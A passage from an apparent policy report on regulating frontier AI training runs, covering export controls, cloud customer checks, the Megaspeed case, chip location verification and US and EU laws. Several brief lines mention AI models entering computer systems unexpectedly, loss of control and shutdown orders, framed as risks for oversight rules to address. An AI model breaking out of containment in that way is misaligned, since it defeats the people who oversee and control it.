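The duties continue after delivery. If a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must still tell the buyer that a later change to the restricted use will need one. For example, if a data centre that served only European companies rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips. Whoever makes that transfer must get the licence, even an operator that had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.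 According to a separate article in the National Law Review (2026), BIS considers licence applications case by case. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, as evidence that the suppliers did not know of a prohibited use.

The notable exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as online shops do. The data centre may provide computing power to a covered company for this purpose alone, if the arrangement is reported to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. An operator relying on the exemption would need the technical monitoring described earlier to be confident that its customer was not also training a chatbot.

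#### The 90-day deadline and the older rule

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies before the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, which means by 17 February 2027 if counted from 19 November 2026. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", in the wording Morrison Foerster quote. WilmerHale point out that BIS neither defines "significant" nor identifies the prohibition that these licences would lift, though BIS seems to have the 12 million TPP trigger in mind. Data centres that apply may also not receive a licence within the 90 days.

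A data centre below the trigger may still need an export licence for its chips. A 2023 export rule requires a licence for chips that are "for an entity" tied to a listed country, and BIS now interprets this to include a covered company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. For example, if a site with 500 H100s rents 300 to a covered Chinese company, that customer uses only about 4.7 million TPP but 60% of the site's capacity.

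BIS maintains that the older rule always had this meaning and advises companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past arrangements contestable, and there is some reason to agree. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. In guidance before the November rule, BIS also assured legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing use. A legislature writing a KYC law should apply it to future rentals and set a clear date for existing customers, because companies will be slow to volunteer information that can expose them to penalties for conduct they thought was legal.

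The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, product, quantity and TPP. These reports would help an authority keep a register of chips, but they don't include what anyone trains on the chips.

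### Why access and frontier training need different thresholds

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They would take about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and in one year they would fall just short of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The example cluster has about 792 million TPP, 66 times the BIS trigger.

A low trigger makes sense for a rule meant to deny access. Export controls are supposed to limit everything a covered company might do with advanced chips, including running existing models, fine-tuning them and testing new methods, all of which can be done with far less than a frontier cluster. A covered company can also rent from several unconnected operators, so a high limit at each one could add up to a lot of compute. If the rule applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP, a Chinese company could rent 16,000 H100s for 69 days without having to be checked, as long as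 it used 16-bit numbers.

BIS may still have set the figure too low. WilmerHale call it "notably low", and the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS's May 2025 guidance had focused on data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review, while 758 H100s draw about one megawatt before cooling, at the power use Sastry and colleagues gave. Because the trigger is fixed in TPP, it will also apply to smaller groups of chips as chips improve.

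Notification of frontier training needs a much higher threshold. Renting 758 H100s for a year costs about US$13 million at US$2 per chip-hour, which a drug company, a car maker or a national weather service might reasonably spend. If each had to prove that it was not training a frontier model, the authority would receive many forms about work that would take at least a decade to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

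TPP does not measure how long a customer uses the chips. Duration is irrelevant to an access rule, which aims to keep certain customers from using the chips at all, but a rule on frontier runs has to count it, although it could use TPP as a first filter. The cluster threshold suggested earlier, 32,000 H100s, comes to about 500 million TPP, or 42 times the BIS trigger. The provider would question customers above that threshold and would still add up chip-hours for those that rented fewer chips for longer.

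### What banking experience suggests

Banks have made these checks for decades, so there is evidence about what they cost and achieve. Some of it is discouraging.

The US Government Accountability Office (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, found that compliance cost the 11 banks it examined between about US$14,000 and US$21 million each in 2018. The three smallest banks spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, while the three largest spent less than 1%. Small cloud providers could face a similar disadvantage if they had to build a full compliance department for a handful of large customers.

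Banks also report too much. Előd Takáts explained why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank that fails to report a criminal may face a large fine, while an unnecessary report costs it little, so it reports almost anything doubtful. Officials then have trouble finding the reports that matter. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute surveyed 19 institutions that had filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the median institution, about 4% of reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. The institute represents banks. Follow-up is also an incomplete measure, because investigators search old reports without contacting the bank. In the Accountability Office's survey of six federal agencies, more than 72% of staff said they had used banks' reports in investigations.

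The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011) that authorities seized or froze well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Nobody knows the true total, and seizure figures don't count criminals whom identity checks deterred. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that the checks stop most laundering.

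Customers can use shell companies to get around identity checks. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification. A cloud provider that accepts a registration certificate as proof of who owns a customer may therefore be relying on a firm that never checked the owner's identity.

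Frontier training is easier to monitor than money laundering in one important respect. Banks look for illegal payments among millions of ordinary ones, whereas very few cloud customers want 28 million chip-hours. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its reporting thresholds in 2024, few enough that officials could read every report. If a provider had 20 customers of that size and spent US$50,000 checking each, the total of US$1 million would be less than 1% of its revenue from the example run alone.

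That advantage shrinks as the threshold falls. The 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer, so the banking evidence applies to it almost directly. The BIS rule falls in between. It affects far fewer customers, but it depends heavily on tracing owners, where the shell-company experiment found poor results, and its presumption gives suppliers a strong reason to treat any doubtful customer as guilty. A frontier rule could avoid many of these problems by basing reports on specific facts, such as a reservation above a set size without proof of notice, rather than on a provider's general suspicion. It should penalise providers that skip the checks and protect those that do them properly but are deceived.

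### Objections and replies

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, supported the aim of the 2024 proposal but objected to several parts. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argues that Americans would have had to hand over documents too, because a provider cannot exempt them until it knows who they are. Providers would have stored foreigners' payment details and the time of every login for long periods. CDT thought this went against the good practice of collecting as little data as possible and might violate European data-protection law.

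As with technical monitoring, a high threshold avoids most of the privacy problem because it excludes individuals and small firms. For the remaining companies, the provider can accept a corporate contact instead of an employee's personal details, as SB 1047 would have allowed. The names of beneficial owners are still personal information, so the law should limit who may see them and for how long.

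CDT's legal objection is harder to answer. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud providers from giving the government subscriber details without a subpoena or other legal process, and an agency rule cannot override a statute. CDT urged Commerce to drop the compelled disclosures, limit them to companies the Act doesn't cover, or explain how they comply with it. Congress could resolve the conflict by enacting a narrow exception. The Act also permits disclosure with the customer's consent, which a provider could request in its contract. However, a court might question whether that consent is valid if the government requires it as a condition of renting the chips.

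If only American providers ask intrusive questions, some customers will rent elsewhere. This objection is stronger against checks on every small account than against checks on frontier clusters, since few companies anywhere can supply 50,000 linked chips. Egan and Heim wanted the United States to seek matching rules abroad for this reason. The BIS rule is meant to achieve the same result through the chip supply, but it has caused some diplomatic friction. Global News reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures. The US government could expect a data centre operator in Singapore to reveal who owns its Chinese customers, and the Chinese government could object if the operator does so.

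Customer lists are also commercially sensitive. Under the BIS rule, a data centre has to give its chip supplier information about its customer checks, and that supplier may sell cloud services itself or have invested in a rival. An independent auditor could examine the files and give the supplier only a signed conclusion. It is unclear whether this would meet BIS's requirement for "sufficient information" to verify compliance, and the comment period is a good time to ask. The problem hardly arises for a domestic frontier rule, because the provider can report directly to the authority.

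Providers may also turn away lawful customers because refusing is simpler than checking. Banks have closed the accounts of whole groups, including charities and money-transfer firms, for similar reasons. A cautious provider might reject any start-up with a Chinese investor or founder, even though section 744.24 does not test for a founder's nationality. The law should require providers to give refused customers written reasons, except where this would reveal an investigation, and should let the authority confirm within a few days that the rental may go ahead.

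## Training outside commercial clouds and across borders

Customer checks work best when the developer and the provider are separate companies and one government has power over both. But some of the largest developers own the chips they train on, and others can rent chips abroad, where a national authority has less power to demand information.

### Who owns frontier compute

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. They do not rent out all of this compute, since Google and Meta train models on their own chips. Google held more compute than any other company, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's custom processors, called TPUs.

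Most specialist AI companies rent their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as almost entirely dependent on the hyperscalers, with OpenAI reportedly renting mostly under long-term contracts. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the exception and owned most of the compute it used before SpaceX bought the company. Anthropic has dedicated partnerships to use Google's and Amazon's chips, and in 2026 it signed a long-term deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*.

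The amount of frontier compute in each group is hard to estimate exactly because the groups overlap. Google trains on its own chips, rents chips to the public and supplies Anthropic, a direct competitor. Another difficulty is that Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them.

Even where an independent provider exists, a customer with a long-term contract can start a new training run without placing a new order. The largest customers are also always far above any billing threshold. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly US$10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which would pay for about 60 runs like the one in the example at the prices assumed there. A law should therefore require notice when a developer assigns chips to a covered run, as well as when it signs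 a contract for them. The provider should also ask its largest customers about their plans every quarter.

### When the developer owns the cluster

Suppose the example developer had bought its 50,000 H100s and installed them in its own building in Ohio. No other company would have a contract or bill that the authority could compare with the developer's notice. The developer would control the outbound data limit and every copy of the logs, and only its own staff could cut the cluster's outside connection. Even if the developer reported everything honestly, the authority could not confirm the reports with anyone else.

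The simplest remedy is to place the provider's duties on whoever controls a large cluster, including a developer that uses it only for its own work. The owner would register the cluster before switching it on. The threshold could be the one suggested earlier, about 32,000 H100s or the equivalent in other chips. The entry would list the owner, site, type and number of chips, power supply and main users, and the owner would update it after any large expansion. Executive Order 14110 called for the reporting of some of this information. The authority would then know where a covered run could happen, but not whether one was happening.

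For that, the authority needs someone to inspect the developer's records. An independent auditor could compare the notice with the building's power readings and with the logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. The developer should pay for the audit, but the authority should choose the auditor, because an auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Even a good auditor sees the site only occasionally and has to rely partly on software that the developer controls.

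An AI authority would see more if it stationed inspectors permanently at the few largest training sites, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. They could order stop drills without warning and ask why a cluster was busy when nobody had filed a notice. If an inspector costs US$400,000 a year, the figure assumed earlier for security staff, employing two for a year would cost less than 0.5% of the price of the example run. Skilled inspectors would be hard to hire, though. Those who work beside the same engineers for years may also become reluctant to criticise them, so the authority should rotate its inspectors.

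**Employees** may know about an unreported run long before an inspector does. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An electrician or a network technician is just as likely to notice an unregistered cluster. The protection should therefore cover all staff, contractors and suppliers, and let them report directly to the authority despite any confidentiality agreement. A tip can be mistaken or malicious, so officials should treat it as a reason to inspect, not as proof.

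Officials can also look for unregistered clusters by comparing the register with chip sales records, as they could for a cloud provider. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as resale or delayed construction. Sales records would miss chips that a company designs for itself, such as Google's TPUs, so officials should start the count with deliveries from the factory.

Power use is another clue. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 50,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each would need about 70 megawatts. A grid operator would notice a new customer of that size, but the load could belong to an ordinary data centre. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a fixed power threshold would miss more training capacity over time.

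Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that any single point of export control will be circumvented. The same seems true of training rules. A legislature with little money should start with registration and delivery records, which need few staff, and send inspectors where the two do not match.

### Divided contracts, intermediaries and linked sites

If a developer rents from several commercial cloud providers, each may receive an order too small for a covered run. Only the authority can add the orders together, so providers should report large rentals to it under the name of the customer's ultimate owner. The total will be wrong if the ownership information is wrong, and it will omit rentals from foreign providers that do not report.

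A provider's customer may also be an intermediary that rents chips for somebody else. The law should make the intermediary identify the company that will use the chips, and hold both companies responsible for a false answer. This works if the authority can reach the intermediary's assets or staff, but less well if the intermediary is a foreign shell company.

Training spread over several sites is mainly a problem for rules that apply to each building separately. Owners should register linked sites as a single cluster, much as BIS treats them in its November 2026 rule, and the developer should report the model's total compute wherever the training takes place. An authority could inspect the domestic sites but would need another government's help with those abroad.

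### The Megaspeed case

An intermediary between a chipmaker and the final user can leave much uncertain, as in the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

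One of the two main allegations is that Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. The other, reported by The New York Times, is that Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, remotely used Nvidia chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, through an arrangement with Megaspeed and its subsidiary Speedmatrix. The data centre's owner, YTL, called the allegations speculative and unsubstantiated, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

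Even if both allegations were true, they might not be equally serious in law. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but it is disputed whether export rules covered renting them out in Malaysia before November 2026.

#### The investigations

The Commerce and Justice departments gave the official American account in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments announced no charges and did not identify the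 chips or the legal provisions involved.

The handling of the case is disputed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the department then handed the case to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions.

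Singapore began a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The authorities found insufficient evidence that a former Megaspeed chief executive had committed such an offence, citing limited information from the United States and elsewhere. But they warned her and barred her from returning because police assessed that she had given inaccurate information about her role. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

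#### The Entity List decision

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence to receive goods covered by US export rules. Officials will generally refuse such licences. BIS gave as its reason a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, in the words quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. **The decision is a finding of risk by a committee of government departments. It is not a court's finding that any company smuggled chips.**

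One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and promised to pursue all legal avenues against it, according to Yeni Safak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. The Straits Times describes another, MSFusion, as a subsidiary of Megaspeed, but MSFusion denies that the two share any ownership.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing might not cover foreign-made chips because BIS had left out a footnote it normally uses to cover them. BIS rejected this reading, as Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports. BIS probably has the better argument, since a separate export rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes.

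The government added Megaspeed to the Entity List seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it, so other suppliers who checked the list in the meantime would not have found Megaspeed there. The delay may have had causes beyond this case. BIS had added no companies to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported that the administration had held back more than 100 other listings to avoid worsening relations with China, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. A frontier training law that lets officials warn other providers about a suspect customer should therefore set a deadline for the warning.

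In the alleged arrangement in Johor, Nvidia designed the chips, Speedmatrix operated them, YTL provided the building and Alibaba used the computing power. If the allegation is right, Nvidia and YTL could each have described their own customer accurately without naming Alibaba. Regulators therefore can't rely on each company knowing only its own customer. At least one company needs a duty to find out who will use the chips, and the authority needs to be able to check the answer.

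### Verifying where chips are

Location verification lets someone check where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in China, whose nearest province is more than 1,500 kilometres away.

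A slow reply proves much less, because network traffic can be rerouted or delayed by congestion. It justifies asking questions but isn't evidence that someone has moved the chip. The chip signs the reply with its built-in secret key, as it would sign a record of a required test, to show that the reply came from the right chip.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found this method less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and recommended combining it with a central chip registry. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious. It concludes that such a centralised system, supported by physical inspections, would be feasible at a significant cost and would produce useful leads, but it finds serious shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to. CSET recommends that a trusted third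 party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported chips. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose from options including on-site audits and location signals. Companies would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

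In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the bill's call for "periodic" audits, arguing that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, since an operator that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation.

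**The act is not yet law.** Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

#### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia acted before Congress did. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from response times, as Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* reported. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Hindustan Times'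 *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, about twice as many as the example cluster has.

Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites. However, TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise customers who refuse. Nvidia is also a poor choice to police its customers alone, because it earns money from them. Megaspeed described itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner.

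#### What a location can't show

A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A critique published by Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. If the Johor allegation is true, a location check would not have detected the problem, because every chip was where it was supposed to be.

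The Chip Security Act would also do little for frontier training rules at home because it covers chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to the example cluster in Ohio. A domestic authority could more simply send an inspector with a list of serial numbers.

### When training crosses borders

Companies already consider regulation when they choose where to build. OpenAI paused a large data-centre project in Britain in 2026, which Reuters attributed to high energy costs and an unfavourable regulatory environment, according to The Decoder. Companies can also move training to wherever chips are available. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter to the commerce secretary in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

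A strict training law could therefore push some runs abroad, though probably not many at short notice. The example developer would have to find 50,000 linked chips, about 70 megawatts of power and a secure building in another country. A company that is choosing a site for its next data centre, or that already owns several data centres, has more freedom over where to train.

A government can reduce the incentive to move training abroad by applying its rules to developers based in the country as well as to computers located there. An American company would then have to notify the US government of a training run in Japan. The EU's duties apply to models sold in its market, so a developer that sells a model there cannot avoid them by training it outside Europe. A developer can still avoid a rule based on location by setting up its headquarters in another country, and a rule based on sales does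 not cover a model that the company never sells.

Using all three tests closes most of these gaps but creates duplicate paperwork. Suppose an American developer trains in Japan and sells in Europe, and both the United States and Japan have adopted notification laws. The developer would have to notify three authorities about the same run. Filing three short forms would cost little compared with a US$167 million run, but three security inspections would cost more. Sending the notice to three authorities would also give spies more places to steal it from.

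Foreign customers may also worry about what American providers and chipmakers tell Washington. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors, which Nvidia denies. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips will preserve global trust in American technology. A European drug company might reasonably hesitate to rent from an American provider if US officials would learn what it was training. The provider could instead report to the authority in the country where the computers are, which could pass on only the facts that an agreement allows, such as the owner, the dates and the compute.

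Governments could coordinate in three ways:

| Approach | What governments would agree | Effect on the run in Japan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | The same definitions, form and security levels | The developer sends one form to three authorities | Each government can still add its own demands |
| Mutual recognition | To accept another authority's checks | One authority inspects the site and the others rely on its certificate | Each government must trust the others' inspectors |
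| Treaty | Binding duties and a way to verify them | An international body could check that all three authorities enforce the rules | Slow to negotiate, especially between rivals |

Shared standards should come first because governments can adopt them without waiting for one another. The most useful would be a common way to count compute. Otherwise, the same training run could be above the notification threshold in one country and below it in another because only one of them counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, shows that shared standards can spread without a treaty. Its members assess one another's enforcement, and countries that do badly face closer scrutiny from foreign banks.

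Mutual recognition would save developers more money. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories, so two teams don't have to visit the same site. For frontier training, though, the EU would have nothing to recognise until Congress passed a notification law. The agreement should also set deadlines for sharing information. Singapore and the United States were both investigating Megaspeed and visited it together, yet Singapore still cited a lack of information from abroad.

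Treaty proposals often borrow from nuclear controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency to certify national rules and a ban on advanced chip imports by countries without certified rules. The ban would give governments a strong reason to join, but only while a few countries control the chip supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet. Such inspections would be difficult to arrange because they would bring inspectors from a rival state into the building that holds the model weights.

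Any treaty covering the leading developers would have to include China, but China's main AI rules apply to services offered to the public, not to training runs. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public in China. Commercial data-centre operators need telecommunications licences, and the Cybersecurity Law requires them to check the identity of many customers. None of these rules appears to set a compute threshold or require notice before training. China would therefore need to create a domestic notification duty before it could share notices under a treaty.

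## Legal authority, the supervising agency and penalties

Each requirement and enforcement measure needs a basis in law, but they don't all need the same law. To demand advance notice, an authority needs only the power to ask questions and punish false answers. To enforce a security level, it needs the power to set standards and enter the building. To stop a training run, it needs the power to give orders. Requiring checks by cloud providers takes a law that covers companies that aren't training models themselves.

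### What existing American law can reach

The example training run takes place in Ohio. If the developer's owners and staff are all American, most of the trade and emergency powers that presidents use against technology companies do not apply to the run.

The Defense Production Act applies to the training run, but it mainly lets officials demand information, as they did under Executive Order 14110. A company that wilfully refuses risks a fine of at most US$10,000, about the cost of running the example cluster for six minutes, or up to a year in prison for those responsible. The Act also lets the president put defence orders ahead of other work and allocate materials and facilities. A president could try to use these powers to take chips away from a training run, but Congress wrote them to get things made, and a court might well doubt that they cover preventing something from being made.

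Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Commerce based the customer checks it proposed for cloud providers in 2024 on this Act, which is why they focused on foreign customers. The president could use the Act to keep a Chinese company off the Ohio cluster, but not to keep an American company off it.

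Export controls have a similar limit, though they can accidentally interrupt domestic work. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the order covered only foreign nationals. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A similar order against the example run would bar foreign engineers from the weights, but American engineers could continue training.

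States can regulate domestic training directly. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even if the farm is elsewhere. That decision weakened the kind of objection a San Francisco developer might raise to California regulating a cluster in Ohio.

The administration has tried to narrow this route without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can erase a state law. He seems right about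 the order, which doesn't change any state law until a court agrees with the task force. The commission's theory also depends on a conflict with a federal scheme, and there is hardly any federal scheme for frontier training.

Only a new federal statute could provide all the legal authority these rules need. Congress can require notices, set a security level, bind cloud providers, and write the exception to the Stored Communications Act that customer reporting may need. The Constitution would still apply, so inspectors would generally need a warrant if a company refused them entry. The Supreme Court held this for workplace safety inspections in 1978, though judges grant such warrants more readily than criminal ones. The statute should set out the procedure for getting a warrant, so that a refusal delays an inspection by a day rather than a month.

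### The rules now on the books

None of the main frontier laws contains all three duties.

| Law | Notice before training | Required security level | Duty on cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None | No fixed level; large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | None for individual runs; large developers register with the state | No fixed level; large developers must describe their protection | None |
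| Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026 | Apparently none | Apparently no fixed level | Apparently none |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the systemic-risk condition, which may be before or after the start | "Adequate" protection, with no fixed level | None |

A federal bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups the Illinois law with the other two as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

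Under California's SB 53, as enacted, developers must report stolen weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a thief copied the example model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under either heading. The state's attorney general can seek up to US$1 million per violation, about ten hours' rent for the example cluster. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones.

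The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. These powers give the Commission strong leverage over a company that wants European customers, but they don't expressly allow it to make a US data centre switch off its chips.

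### Federal policy by agreement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI security, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The government uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. According to MeriTalk, the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Because the access comes when a model is ready to share, the order does not address training.

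On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord with the president. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they promised internal controls that track what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, an independent committee to oversee the teams, and outside auditors. The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

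On 3 December, the companies set deadlines for their promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. The controls on unexpected access come close to a containment rule, but each company sets its own standard and nobody can fine it for failing to meet that standard.

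The meeting included members of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for AI. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, three days before the example developer's notice would be due under the rule suggested earlier.

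Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders have told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification". But no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting. A company could start the example run on 3 May without telling the government, whether or not it had signed the Accord.

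### The bills in Congress

Three House bills would replace some of this with law. They act at different moments in a model's life.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Emergency orders can suspend it; no notice of each run | Not covered | Not covered, though reviewers would see information about it later |
| Internal use | Emergency orders; quarterly risk summaries from large developers | Apparently not covered | Not covered |
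| Release | Public report at release; emergency orders | Shutdown orders | Government review beforehand |
| Agency in charge | Commerce | Homeland Security | Commerce, with the National Security Agency as reviewer |
| Position in early December 2026 | In committee; sponsors divided over a redraft | In committee | In committee |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to the rules discussed here. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. A large developer would have to file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts before developing such a model. This statement registers the company but does not notify the authority of individual training runs, which it would have to discover for itself.

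The bill's heavier duties also apply only to large developers, defined as those that have taken in more than US$50 million and spent at least US$1 billion on AI over three years. If the example run were its developer's main expense, the developer would fall far below the spending threshold. It would still have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was injured, which improves on California's rule. But it would not have to register, publish a security plan or undergo an audit. A drafter worried about theft should remove the spending test from the security duties.

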